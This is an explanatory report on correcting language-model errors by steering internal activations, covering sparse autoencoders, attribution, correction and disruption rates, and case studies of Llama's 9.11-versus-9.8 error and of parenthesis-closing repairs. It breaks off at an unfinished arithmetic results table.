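# Correcting a Model's Errors by Changing Its Internal Features

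## How an answer can be changed from inside the model

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a score for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. The program running it picks a high-scoring token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. In computing the scores, the network produces many intermediate numbers, which researchers call activations. Activation steering means changing some of those numbers during the run to change the output. When the goal is to correct a wrong answer, people sometimes call this latent debugging, though most of the literature uses "activation steering", "feature steering" or "model repair".

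Correcting errors this way assumes that some wrong answers have an identifiable cause inside the network, and that the network already contains most of what the right answer requires. If so, weakening the cause or strengthening features that compete with it should correct the answer without retraining. This works in some cases and fails in others, so it is useful to measure how many wrong answers a given change corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong.

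### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, survey the methods for finding and changing what goes on in those layers, and most of what follows in this part agrees with their definitions. Each token has a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Call its value at some point h. A layer leaves h in place and adds to it:

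new h = h + (output of the attention block) + (output of the feed-forward block)

The attention block consists of attention heads. Each head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current token's stream. The feed-forward block consists of neurons and processes one token at a time. Each neuron compares the token's stream with a fixed pattern and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires.

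Because everything in the stream is added together, the final scores are roughly a sum of contributions from individual heads and neurons. The sum is approximate because it ignores the rescaling that real models apply to the stream between blocks. This additive structure is why it makes sense to measure one component's contribution to an answer and remove only that contribution.

However, individual neurons are awkward to work with. A network represents more properties than it has neurons by using directions in activation space that are nearly perpendicular to one another, which researchers call superposition. A single neuron may therefore fire for several unrelated properties, so silencing it disturbs all of them. A feature, by contrast, is a single property, represented by a direction d in activation space and present with some strength f on a given input.

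The usual tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on the activations of the language model while leaving the model itself alone. Its encoder turns h into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

h ≈ f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + f₃·d₃ + … + a constant

Training minimises the squared difference between h and its rebuilt version, plus a penalty on the total size of the feature strengths. The penalty keeps most of the strengths at zero. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as h has entries.

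The features come without names, so a person or another language model labels each one by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. The label is a guess, and the dictionary may not contain every feature the model uses, as Jørgensen and Hansen point out in *Steering LLMs?* (2026).

### A repair in four steps

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, built an interactive tool that lets a user review which internal components contributed to a prediction, form a hypothesis about which one is at fault, and test it by changing that component. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, but the procedure also applies to language models. If a repair is meant to work on more than one input, the full procedure is to notice an error, find the features that contribute to it, change them, and try the same change on other inputs.

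Take an imaginary model that must choose the larger of 3.9 and 3.10, and picks 3.10. (The example simplifies a real error, in which a language model ranked 9.11 above 9.8.) Two features bear on the choice. One has the label "quantity", has strength f₁ = 1.0 and favours 3.9. The other has the label "chapter and verse", because it is active on biblical references, and it favours 3.10, since verse 10 comes after verse 9. Its strength is f₂ = 0.8. Suppose that the right answer's score leads the wrong answer's score by

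lead = 2·f₁ − 3·f₂ = 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4

The lead is negative, so the model errs, though not by much.

Researchers do not have this formula in front of them and must estimate each feature's share. The slow method is to intervene on one component at a time, rerun the model and record how the lead changes. The intervention can be an ablation, which sets the component to zero, or a patch, which copies in the component's value from a run on a different input. Either way every component costs a run of its own. The quick method multiplies a feature's strength by the gradient, that is, by the rate at which the lead changes per unit of the feature:

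attribution of f = f × (∂ lead / ∂ f)

In the example, this gives +2.0 for "quantity" and −2.4 for "chapter and verse", so "chapter and verse" is the suspected cause of the error. The attributions are exact here because the lead is a weighted sum. In a real network, the gradient is reliable only for small changes, and removing a feature is often a large change. Zhang and colleagues therefore use gradient scores to screen candidates before the actual intervention.

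Either of two changes corrects the answer. Setting f₂ to 0 raises the lead from −0.4 to 2.0. Raising f₁ to 1.5 and leaving f₂ unchanged gives a lead of 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6.

These are two of several possible operations. Written in terms of the residual stream, they all come down to adding some multiple of d to h:

| Operation | New strength of the feature | What the edit adds to h |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0 | −f·d |
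| Clamping | a chosen value v | (v − f)·d |
| Scaling | (1 + m)·f | m·f·d |
| Addition | f + α | α·d |

An SAE's decoder never rebuilds h perfectly, so Jørgensen and Hansen, following earlier work, first record the reconstruction error r = h − ĥ, where ĥ is the rebuilt version. They then clamp one feature from f to v, decode, and add r back. The result is exactly h + (v − f)·d, so only the clamped feature's contribution changes. Without adding r back, the edit would also remove whatever the SAE had failed to capture, and some of the changes in the output would be unrelated to the feature.

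The operations differ in which inputs they affect. Ablation and scaling do nothing on inputs where the feature is already zero. Addition changes the model's activations on every input where it is applied, and clamping to a value above zero does so wherever the feature doesn't already have that value. This matters for side effects because ablating a rarely active feature has no effect on most questions, whereas adding a constant vector affects all of them.

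The direction d also doesn't have to come from an SAE. In their course notes *Steering*, Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii (2024) compute it from pairs of prompts with the same meaning, one that the model gets right and one that it gets wrong. The direction is the average difference between the two sets of activations. The best strength for the push varies, so it needs tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen tried clamping values from 100 to 575 and chose one for each feature, reasoning that different features need different amounts.

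Correcting an answer is not very hard, at least when the fault is conspicuous. Labarta and colleagues gave their tool to eight machine-learning researchers and engineers, seven of whom had never used steering. In one task, text overlaid on a picture had misled CLIP; in the other, swapping a man for a woman shifted its guess about a person's job towards lower-status work. All eight participants corrected the predictions in both tasks, mostly by suppressing components. The errors in these tasks had visible causes, and Labarta and colleagues warn against expecting such success on subtler faults. One participant fixed the overlaid-text case on the fourth attempt without having recognised what the problem was or which component caused it. A corrected answer is therefore weak evidence that anyone has understood the error, since quite a few changes may correct it when there are many components to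 try and only a small gap between the wrong answer and the right one.

Three of the eight participants raised the same worry themselves, that correcting one prediction does not guarantee anything about others. The imaginary model shows how bad this can get. Ask it which verse comes later, 3:9 or 3:10. The two features favour the same numbers as before, but now 3:10 is the right answer, so the signs reverse:

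lead = 3·f₂ − 2·f₁ = 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4

The model is right. Setting f₂ to 0, as in the repair above, drops the lead to −2.0. This ablation breaks every verse question of this form on which "quantity" is active at all, because it leaves only the negative term. Raising f₁ to 1.5 breaks this question too (2.4 − 3.0 = −0.6), but the model would still be right on a verse question where f₂ was 1.2 (3.6 − 3.0 = 0.6). Deleting the "chapter and verse" feature everywhere is a crude repair, because the feature is useful and just happened to be active on the wrong question.

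### What steering leaves alone

Steering directly changes chosen activations inside the model, unlike other ways to correct an answer. Someone could replace "3.10" with "3.9" after the model has produced it, but that edits only the output, and the network would compute the same wrong scores next time. Adding "treat these as decimal numbers" to the prompt does change the activations, but only through the input, and nobody chooses which ones change. A programmer could also change the code around the model to send number comparisons to a calculator.

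The remaining option is to change the weights, the fixed numbers learned in training that determine how the network computes activations from an input. A weight edit lasts until someone undoes it, while steering lasts only while the intervention is running. The same feature can guide both. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find features in image classifiers, then uses those features to permanently rescale the classifiers' final-layer weights. Even specialists confuse steering with changing the weights. In the study by Labarta and colleagues, four of the eight participants thought the steering slider adjusted weights, one thought it fine-tuned the model (trained it further), and only one understood that it multiplied an activation.

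### Counting corrections and disruptions

Whether ablating "chapter and verse" is worthwhile depends on how many decimal questions and how many verse questions the model receives. Three quantities settle the matter. Let e be the share of questions that the model gets wrong before the intervention. The correction rate c is the share of those wrong answers that become right. The disruption rate b is the share of originally right answers that become wrong. Corrections then make up e·c of all questions and disruptions make up (1 − e)·b, so

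net gain = e·c − (1 − e)·b

Suppose an intervention fixes c = 20% of a model's wrong answers and breaks b = 5% of its right ones. If the model gets 30% of 1,000 questions wrong, the intervention fixes 60 of its 300 errors and breaks 35 of its 700 right answers, so accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points. If the model gets only 10% wrong, the intervention fixes 20 of its 100 errors and breaks 45 of its 900 right answers, so accuracy falls by 2.5 points. The intervention breaks even when the model's error rate is e = b/(b + c), which is 20% here.

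Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same identity for an extra model call that revises an earlier answer (his term for disruption is "corruption"). The identity follows from counting, so it holds for any before-and-after comparison on the same questions. To raise accuracy, the correction rate has to exceed 3 times the disruption rate when the model starts at 75% accuracy, and 19 times when it starts at 95%. As models improve, a repair therefore has to become much more selective to avoid lowering accuracy.

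A seemingly helpful step can make a model much less accurate. When Reitich gave Llama 3.2 worked solutions from another model, Mistral, on 500 arithmetic problems, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers (about 40%). But it also changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled only 10 of its 173 right ones. The rates evidently apply to a particular operation on a particular set of questions, so it is risky to assume they hold in another setting.

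Accuracy before and after a change is also not enough to determine the number of corrections and disruptions. Reitich cites a published result in which GPT-4, asked to revise its own answers, fell from 191 correct out of 200 to 183. The net loss of eight could come from eight disruptions and no corrections, or from seventeen disruptions and nine corrections.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for an edit to internal features. Its image classifier first computes a strength for each of many named concepts, then chooses a class from those strengths alone. The edit adds a fixed amount to every concept that a set of labels marks as present in the image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it corrected 41.08% of the errors and changed 2.67% of the right answers. The classifier had misclassified 18.26% of the images, so the formula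 gives a gain of 7.50 − 2.18 = 5.32 points, which matches the rise in accuracy from 81.74% to 87.06%. On a set of bird photographs, the edit corrected 60.67% of the errors and changed 9.92% of the right answers, for a gain of 6.7 points. Stronger edits did considerably more damage.

These conditions are favourable because the edit relies on a list of the concepts in each image, which a model in ordinary use would not have. For the training images, Shi and colleagues made the lists by running an object detector that searched only for concepts associated with the image's true class. If they made the test lists the same way, those lists contained information about the correct answer.

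### Why a random control is needed

A correction rate can mislead on its own, because almost any disturbance of a network will flip some answers. Suppose each question has two options and a meaningless disturbance flips 10% of all answers. Every wrong answer that flips becomes right, so the disturbance has a correction rate of 10% even though it is unrelated to the cause of the errors. Searching makes the problem worse, because someone who tries a thousand features on one failing question may well find a few that flip the answer by luck.

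The remedy is to apply the same intervention to randomly chosen features, keeping the strength and number of features the same, and to compare the results on questions not used in the search. Shi and colleagues shuffled the link between concept names and internal positions while boosting the same number of concepts per image. Accuracy on ImageNet was then 81.08%, slightly below where it started, and accuracy on the bird photographs fell from 76.46% to 53.54%, so the gains depended on boosting the right concepts. This kind of control tests only whether the choice of feature mattered. If random edits usually ruin the output, a repair can easily outperform them and still break more answers than it fixes.

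### Origins

The practice developed outside language models. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) examined a network that generates pictures, and spent about ten minutes picking out the 20 of 512 units in one layer that were most active on images with visible flaws. Setting those units to zero reduced a standard measure of distance from real photographs from 43.16 to 27.14, whereas zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict named concepts first, such as bone spurs in a knee x-ray, and to grade the disease from those. Replacing two predicted concepts with their true values cut the typical grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a four-grade scale. In one version, trained with too little weight on the concepts, supplying the true values made the grades slightly worse, presumably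 because the internal numbers no longer matched the concepts they were named after. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) had crowd workers inspect the features of small text classifiers, switched off the irrelevant ones with a mask of zeros, and retrained the output layer. One classifier, for Christian and atheist texts, relied on the names of people who posted in its training data. After debugging, its macro F1 score (an average over the two classes) rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages from elsewhere and fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on texts like those it had trained on. *LM-Debugger* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) brought interactive debugging to transformer language models, with a tool for inspecting how GPT-2 builds a single prediction and for shifting its behaviour by intervening on a few of its internal vectors.

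## Case reports: the model that thought 9.11 was larger than 9.8

The imaginary model that confused decimals with verse numbers has a real counterpart in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model whose weights Meta released in July 2024. When asked which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11, it often picks 9.11.

Researchers have reported fixing this error in two ways by changing the model's internal activations. In October 2024, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, suppressed neurons associated with Bible verses. In August 2025, Sandoval (*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*) copied the output of one layer's attention block from a run in which the model answered correctly into a run in which it did not.

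### Suppressing neurons by description

Transluce's tool, described in *Monitor* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), depends on a database of short English descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain how they built the database. They ran a large collection of chats and web pages through the model and kept, for each neuron, the excerpts on which it was most active. A language model then proposed 25 descriptions of the neuron from those excerpts. A second model, the simulator, used each description to predict how active the neuron would be on fresh text. The description whose predictions correlated best with the real activations went into the database. The work cost about $21,000, or roughly five cents per neuron.

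On a sample of 100 neurons, the average correlation was 0.61 for the machine-written descriptions and 0.55 for those a human expert wrote. The simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions, which may have raised their score. With a simulator that had no such training, the scores were 0.38 and 0.34. So the machine-written descriptions are about as good as a person's, but they leave much of a neuron's activity unexplained.

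Neuron descriptions are based mostly on the texts that activate each neuron most strongly. Choi and colleagues noticed that the neurons that matter for a particular answer are sometimes active at more ordinary levels, where the descriptions may not apply.

Monitor first ranks neurons by their activation or by their attribution to part of the answer, which it computes as activation times gradient. A language model that Transluce calls the AI linter then groups the top neurons by description and flags groups that seem irrelevant to the question. Finally, the user types a phrase for a concept, and Monitor weakens or strengthens the neurons whose descriptions match it.

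For the decimal question, the linter flagged neurons about September 11, gravity and Bible verses. These associations probably arise because Americans write 11 September as 9/11, falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, and 9:8 and 9:11 look like verse numbers. It isn't obvious why the gravity neurons would favour 9.11, since gravity is associated with 9.8, the right answer.

Meng and colleagues then tested the repair on 1,280 comparisons, choosing 500 neurons by description and setting them to zero. Without this change, the model got 55% right. Zeroing random neurons left accuracy at 54–57%. Zeroing the Bible-verse neurons raised it to 76%, and combining three groups of neurons raised it to 79% according to their table, or 77% according to their text.

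If the 1,280 questions were independent, the sampling error on the first figure would be about 1.4 percentage points, so the gain of 21 points is not noise. However, Meng and colleagues found the neurons and tested them on the same small set of comparisons, so the gain on other numbers could be smaller. The starting score was also very low, since guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%, and the repaired model still got more than a fifth of the questions wrong.

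A model can also score near 50% by almost always picking the number in the same position. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested several open models of similar size on pairs of numbers in different notations. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number. Any edit that disrupted such a pattern might raise accuracy, even if the edited neurons had nothing to do with the Bible.

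As with GPT-4's revisions of its own answers, the two accuracies don't determine how many answers the repair broke. The model began with an error rate of 45%, so the correction rate c and the disruption rate b must satisfy

0.45·c − 0.55·b = 0.21

The repair lowered the error rate from 45% to 24%. Sandoval describes this as a 21% reduction, which understates it, because a drop of 21 points is nearly half of the original rate. This net change could mean that the repair corrected 47% of the errors and broke no right answers, or that it corrected every error and broke 44% of the right answers. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range between them is wide.

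The random control shows that the choice of neurons mattered, but it is fairly weak. Randomly chosen neurons may be almost inactive on a question about decimals, so zeroing them out may change little. A stronger test would zero out neurons that are as active as the Bible-verse neurons but have descriptions unrelated to verses, dates or numbers.

Such a test would help decide between the three explanations that Meng and colleagues offer. The first is that the model orders the numbers as Bible verses, as the imaginary model did. The second is that the Bible neurons are a general distraction, in which case silencing other irrelevant but active neurons should help about as much. The third is that these neurons have several roles, and the one that causes the error has nothing to do with the Bible.

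Some evidence supports the last of these. Choi and colleagues report "bible" neurons that are active on text with no biblical content, and suggest superposition as a possible reason. Group names such as "Bible verses" are less reliable still, because they summarize neuron descriptions that are themselves summaries. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), which used Transluce's system to study ethical reasoning in the same model, notes that the system scores each neuron's description against real activations but never does this for a group's title.

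A user on the forum LessWrong reported using Monitor in the same way, in a comment under Transluce's founding announcement. The user asked Llama how many r's there are in "berry", and it answered zero. The user then found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities ("Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees), suppressed them, and got the right answer, two. This is one question with no control, so it shows only that the procedure can produce another plausible explanation and another corrected answer.

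Meng and colleagues also describe a different kind of error, in which the model responded that it did not know who the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini was. When they suppressed neurons associated with not knowing, the model gave information about Carlini that it had not given before.

A single success is stronger evidence here than it is for 9.8 and 9.11, because a model can easily get a two-way choice right by luck but is very unlikely to describe an obscure researcher correctly that way. Suppressing neurons can't add facts, so the information must already have been in the weights. But the "don't know" neurons are useful, and suppressing them might also make the model invent a biography for someone it has no information about. To find out, one would have to ask about many people, including some the model has no information about, and count the inventions as well as the recovered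 facts.

### Copying attention from a correct run

Sandoval starts by observing that the error depends on the layout of the prompt, even when the wording of the question stays the same. The model answers correctly when the question ends with "Answer:". It fails when the question sits between "Q:" and "A:", and it usually or always fails in the official chat format, which adds markers for the user's turn and the model's turn.

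Sandoval used the logit lens to find where the runs diverge. This method converts the residual stream after each layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. After layer 25 of 32, the token "9" became the top prediction in the format that works, while its probability stayed at 0.3% in the question-and-answer format. Both "9.8" and "9.11" begin with the token "9", so this measurement shows when the model starts to predict a number but not which one, although Sandoval treats "9" as the first token of the right answer.

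To repair the error, Sandoval patched activations from a run on the format that works into a run on the format that fails. Copying whole layers produced gibberish. Copying only the attention block's output at layer 10, and letting the feed-forward block process it as usual, corrected the answer. The same operation failed at layers 9 and 11, as did copying only the feed-forward output at layer 10. Copying from the failing run into the correct one produced the error.

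This experiment is useful for understanding the error, but not as a repair in ordinary use, because it requires a correct run on the same question. Anyone who has such a run already knows the answer, and if they know which format works, they can use that format instead.

Sandoval reports that the repair succeeded in 1,000 of 1,000 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. These runs all used the same prompt at temperature 0, where the program always picks the highest-scoring token, so the answer is the same each time apart from rare differences in rounding. The thousand runs are therefore a single observation, and the confidence interval has no bearing on whether the repair would work on a different question.

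Some of the reported rates are hard to reconcile with this setting. The chat format's failure rate is reported as 95% in one place and 100% in another, though a deterministic program should fail always or never. In a comparison of six model families and sizes, Sandoval ran each model ten times and reports error rates such as 25%, 85% and 95%, but ten runs can only give multiples of 10%.

The results for different pairs of numbers are more informative:

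| Pair | Format that should work | Question-and-answer format | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | correct | wrong | succeeded |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | correct | correct | not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | correct | correct | not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | correct | correct | not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | unclear | wrong | failed |

Only two of the five tested pairs produced the error, and the repair fixed one of them, yet Sandoval writes that the intervention succeeds whenever the error appears and puts this at 80% of the tested pairs. The repair's failure on 10.9 and 10.11 is not very surprising, because the model's answer was unclear even in the better format and there was no clean correct run to copy from.

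Details of the method are also uncertain. In the main text, Sandoval copies the attention block's output, but the instructions for reproducing the work describe a different operation, replacing the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The copying is done by position in the prompt, and the extra "Q:" shifts every later word, so the same position holds different words in the two runs. The "good" prompt printed in one appendix is also almost identical to the prompt another appendix lists as failing.

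### The claim about even-numbered heads

Layer 10 has 32 attention heads, numbered 0 to 31. Sandoval reports that copying any eight even-numbered heads corrects the answer, that copying seven or fewer always fails, and that no combination of odd-numbered heads works. Sandoval concludes that the function of a transformer's heads depends on their numbering, with even heads comparing numbers and odd heads doing something else.

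This would be very strange, because a head's number has no effect on the computation. The attention block adds up the outputs of its heads, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) states formally that renumbering the heads and moving their weights accordingly leaves the output unchanged. Nothing about the numbering would therefore lead training to favor even-numbered heads.

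*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 8B model's 32 heads share 8 sets of keys and values, the numbers that heads use to match earlier tokens and pass on their information. In the usual implementation, heads 0 to 3 share one set, heads 4 to 7 share the next, and so on. Each group contains two even heads and two odd ones, so Sandoval's division into even and odd heads does not match the only grouping that the architecture provides.

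Suppose that exactly 16 of the 32 heads could correct the error and that the heads were numbered arbitrarily. There are about 601 million ways to choose 16 heads out of 32, and only one contains all the even heads. Even if exactly two had to come from each group of four, there would be 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, ways. A fault in the code that selects or copies the heads could easily produce a perfect even–odd split, and seems a much more likely explanation than a property of the model.

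The paper also contradicts itself on how many heads are needed. The introduction states that all 32 heads are necessary and that no subset achieves even partial success. A later chart shows each even-numbered head succeeding alone, while the chart beside it shows every set of fewer than eight heads failing.

Sandoval's explanation for the threshold of eight doesn't work either. Sandoval argues that the right answer requires five SAE features to be active, that each even head contributes to two or three of them, and that eight heads are needed to guarantee all five. But picking one head for each feature would cover all five with at most five heads. Some sets of seven would then succeed, whereas Sandoval reports that they all fail.

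The reported running time is another problem. Testing every combination of the 16 even heads, and of the 16 odd heads, means 131,070 combinations, or about 6.6 million runs at 50 runs each. Sandoval reports a total time of four to five hours on one graphics processor, handling one prompt at a time. That would require more than 360 complete answers per second, far more than an 8-billion-parameter model can produce under those conditions.

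Nobody appears to have published a replication or a rebuttal, but *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It studied six models that compare four-digit whole numbers with at least 98% accuracy, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the predecessor of Sandoval's model. The researchers patched each head separately and measured how far the answer moved. In the Llama model, the effect was spread over many heads. Of the ten heads with the largest effects, five are even-numbered and five are odd-numbered, and none is in layer 10. These results show no even–odd division, but they don't directly refute Sandoval's claim, because whole numbers are easier to compare than decimals and the model is slightly different.

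*Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself and identified 59 of its 1,024 heads as important for mathematical calculation. It reports that the arrangement of important heads follows a pattern by layer.

The claim has nevertheless spread, and a news item from Sandoval's own university, NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, adds a mistake to it. Sandoval found that the repair worked only when at least 60% of the attention pattern was replaced, but the item reports a 60% improvement in accuracy. It also says the repair left overall performance unaffected, which Sandoval did not test.

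Without the even-head claim, the remaining claims are that the prompt's layout changes the model's answer to one question, and that copying the attention output at layer 10 from one layout to the other transfers this change. Both are plausible but rest on very few observations.

### What a repair proves about the cause

In both accounts, the model can produce the right answer, but something irrelevant overrides it. Both also report that a repair needed a group of components. Sandoval's results table lists a success rate of zero for single heads, and Meng and colleagues zeroed 500 neurons at once.

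Transluce and Sandoval disagree about whether anyone can isolate the cause. Transluce attributes the error to particular neurons with irrelevant meanings and finds that removing them helps. Sandoval argues that the same components produce both the right and the wrong answer, and that the prompt format only changes how strongly they are active. Sandoval calls this "irremediable entanglement" and cites as evidence that 16 of the 20 strongest SAE features at layer 10 were the same in the runs that gave right and wrong answers, and that steering individual neurons failed.

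The failed steering is weaker evidence than it seems. Sandoval chose the eight neurons whose activity rose most between the working format and the chat format, then pushed their activity towards its values in the correct run. Most of them hardly differed between the two runs, so the steering changed their activity little. Changing eight such neurons may fail even if changing 500 works, and Sandoval did not repeat Transluce's intervention.

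Sandoval describes SAE features 25523 and 22441 as format detectors in layer 10, but elsewhere describes features with the same numbers, amplified by the same ratios, as numerical features in layer 13. Each layer has its own dictionary, so a feature number in one layer has no connection with the same number in another, which makes the match hard to explain. Sandoval also acknowledges that the labels come from activation patterns and that nobody has tested the features by ablating them.

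Other explanations concern how models read and represent numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to tokenization. The model receives 9.11 as the three tokens "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", so it compares 11 with 9. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models represent a number digit by digit rather than as a single value. When Llama 3 8B compared numbers that differed in one digit, it made about as many errors when that digit was in the units as in the tens or hundreds. A model that compared whole values should make most of its errors when only the units differ, because those numbers are closest. Sandoval builds on this account, but digit-by-digit representation alone doesn't explain the decimal error. A strict digit-by-digit comparison would get 9.8 and 9.11 right, because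 8 is larger than 1 in the first decimal place. The model must also be reading "11" as a whole number.

Sandoval's five pairs happen to test this. In all five, reading the digits after the point as a whole number gives the wrong answer (in 7.85 and 7.9, for example, 85 is larger than 9), and verse order does too, for the same reason. Yet the model was wrong only on the two pairs that contain a number ending in .11. This could be a coincidence in so small a set, or the numeral 11 could have associations of its own, such as September 11. Either way, both rules predict five errors and the model made two, so neither rule fully explains the errors.

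A successful repair doesn't establish which of these explanations is correct. The reasoning resembles that of lesion studies in neuroscience, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares with ablation in neural networks. If damage to a brain region removes an ability, researchers assume that the region was involved in producing it. A repair by ablation removes a mistake instead, so Transluce's result supports the claim that many of the errors on those 1,280 questions depended on the Bible-verse neurons being active. Concluding that the model was thinking about the Bible also requires assuming that the neurons were doing what their descriptions suggest.

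Even the narrower conclusion needs some care, because ablating one component changes what later components do. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads and found that later components partly compensated, though the amount varied from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. The change in the answer therefore reflects both the removal and the compensation.

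A repair can also work by outweighing the cause of an error without removing it. In the imaginary model, raising the "quantity" feature corrected the answer even though the "chapter and verse" feature had caused the error. Some researchers do this deliberately. In *Failure by Interference*, for example, Rai, Miller and colleagues (2025) strengthen components that reliably favour the right answer. The success of such a repair reveals little about what caused the error.

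Sandoval's copying replaces the failing run's attention output with the correct run's, so it can't show whether the failing run contained something harmful or lacked something helpful. The test in the opposite direction is good evidence that the output of layer 10 decides the answer on these two prompts, but it swaps the same two outputs, so it can't distinguish these possibilities either. Zeroing the attention output in the failing run would be a cleaner test of whether that output contains something harmful, provided the model still produced coherent text.

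Sandoval reports one experiment that ruled out a suspected cause, the share of layer 10's attention output that came from format tokens such as headers and markers. This share was 75.6% in the failing format and 59.4% in the working format, but setting it to values between 40% and 60% did not correct the answer. The difference was a side effect of the format, and comparing the two runs without any intervention would have suggested the wrong cause.

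The corresponding test of the Bible-verse explanation would be to strengthen the neurons on questions the model answers correctly. If the explanation is right, new errors should appear on pairs where verse order and decimal order disagree, but not where they agree. If errors appeared on both kinds of pair, general distraction would be the better explanation.

The two repairs may act on the same causal chain. Changing the attention output at layer 10 changes the input to every later neuron, so Sandoval's repair might work partly by reducing the activity of the neurons that Transluce zeroed. Nobody seems to have measured their activity before and after the copying, although the tools to do so exist. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces circuits of neurons in the same model. It selects neurons by their attribution on the task, uses the same set of descriptions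 only to interpret them, and then multiplies their activations by a chosen factor to see whether the answer changes. So far it has applied this method to questions about state capitals, among other tasks.

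## Controlled experiments on code and arithmetic

Both repairs of the 9.11 error started from a single failing question. In the experiments below, researchers start from a task, choose what to change using one set of examples, and measure the effect on another. The tasks range in difficulty from picking one token out of four to writing a program that is both correct and secure.

### Closing parentheses and simple sums

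Rai and colleagues tested seven models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, on unfinished lines of Python such as `print(str(str(454`. Three parentheses are open, so the right continuation is `)))`. Each model has a single token for one, two, three or four closing parentheses, so the task is a choice between four tokens. Every model was almost perfect when one or two parentheses were needed. When four were needed, Llama 2 7B scored 1% and all the GPT-2 models, of which there were four, scored 0%. Larger models were not always better. When three were needed, GPT-2 XL scored 0% and the much smaller GPT-2 Medium scored 93%.

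To find out why, Rai and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's and neuron's contribution at the last token, instead of to the whole residual stream. They counted a component as right on a prompt if it scored the right token at least as high as the three alternatives. Most of the components that were right at least 70% of the time reached that rate for only one of the four answers. But one head in layer 30 of CodeLlama, a model trained on code, was right on almost every prompt, whichever answer the prompt required. The whole model averaged 96%, because the combined output of unreliable components sometimes outweighed that of a reliable head.

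Even the good components are not very selective. One CodeLlama neuron raises the scores of `)))` and `))))` together, so it helps a wrong answer along with the right one. To measure this, Rai and colleagues say that a component promotes a token if it gives that token at least half of its highest score for any token. Precision P is the share of a component's promotions that are right. Recall R is the share of prompts needing a given token on which the component promotes it. The F1 score combines the two:

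F1 = 2·P·R / (P + R)

The experiments found no components with high precision. The models seem to reach their answers by adding up many contributions that each favour several tokens, with the correct token usually slightly ahead.

The repair, called RASteer, ranks components by how many of the four answers they handle with at least 70% accuracy, and breaks ties by F1. It then multiplies the outputs of the top-ranked components by a single factor between 1.1 and 2.0, which the researchers chose for each model on a separate set of prompts. It boosts the same heads by the same factor at every token, because in ordinary use nobody knows in advance where a closing parenthesis is due or how many the line needs.

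A modest boost to the reliable heads can be enough because they only have to outweigh the faulty components, which are still there. Raising the "quantity" feature corrected the imaginary model for the same reason.

Strengthening ten attention heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on lines that need three or four parentheses. With 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on lines that need one to four parentheses, except GPT-2 Small on lines that need four. The models still got lines that need one or two right, so on this task the repair had a correction rate close to 100% and introduced almost no new errors. Strengthening neurons instead had little effect, especially in the smaller models.

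Rai and colleagues don't know why the repair fails on GPT-2 Small. It works on GPT-2 Medium, yet the two models have the same number of heads that are accurate on four parentheses, and their top heads have similar F1 scores. They conclude that some other factor explains the failure.

The test was also easier than it appears from the figures, because all 150 test prompts for a given answer are the same line of code with a different three-digit number. The results therefore show that the repair doesn't depend on the number, but they are little evidence of how well it works on real code, where the open parentheses may be many lines back. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may have exaggerated the method's effectiveness.

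They checked for damage to ordinary programming with HumanEval, a standard set of 164 problems. With 20 heads strengthened, CodeLlama solved one problem fewer (30.48% to 29.87%), Pythia 6.9B one more (10.36% to 10.97%), and Llama 2 nine more (11.58% to 17.07%). Strengthening up to 60 heads lowered CodeLlama's and Pythia's scores by 1 to 1.5 percentage points, so any harm was small on balance.

#### Arithmetic

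The same method helped less with arithmetic. Rai and colleagues tested three models on sums with two operands between 0 and 500, and strengthened the 30 heads with the highest recall.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
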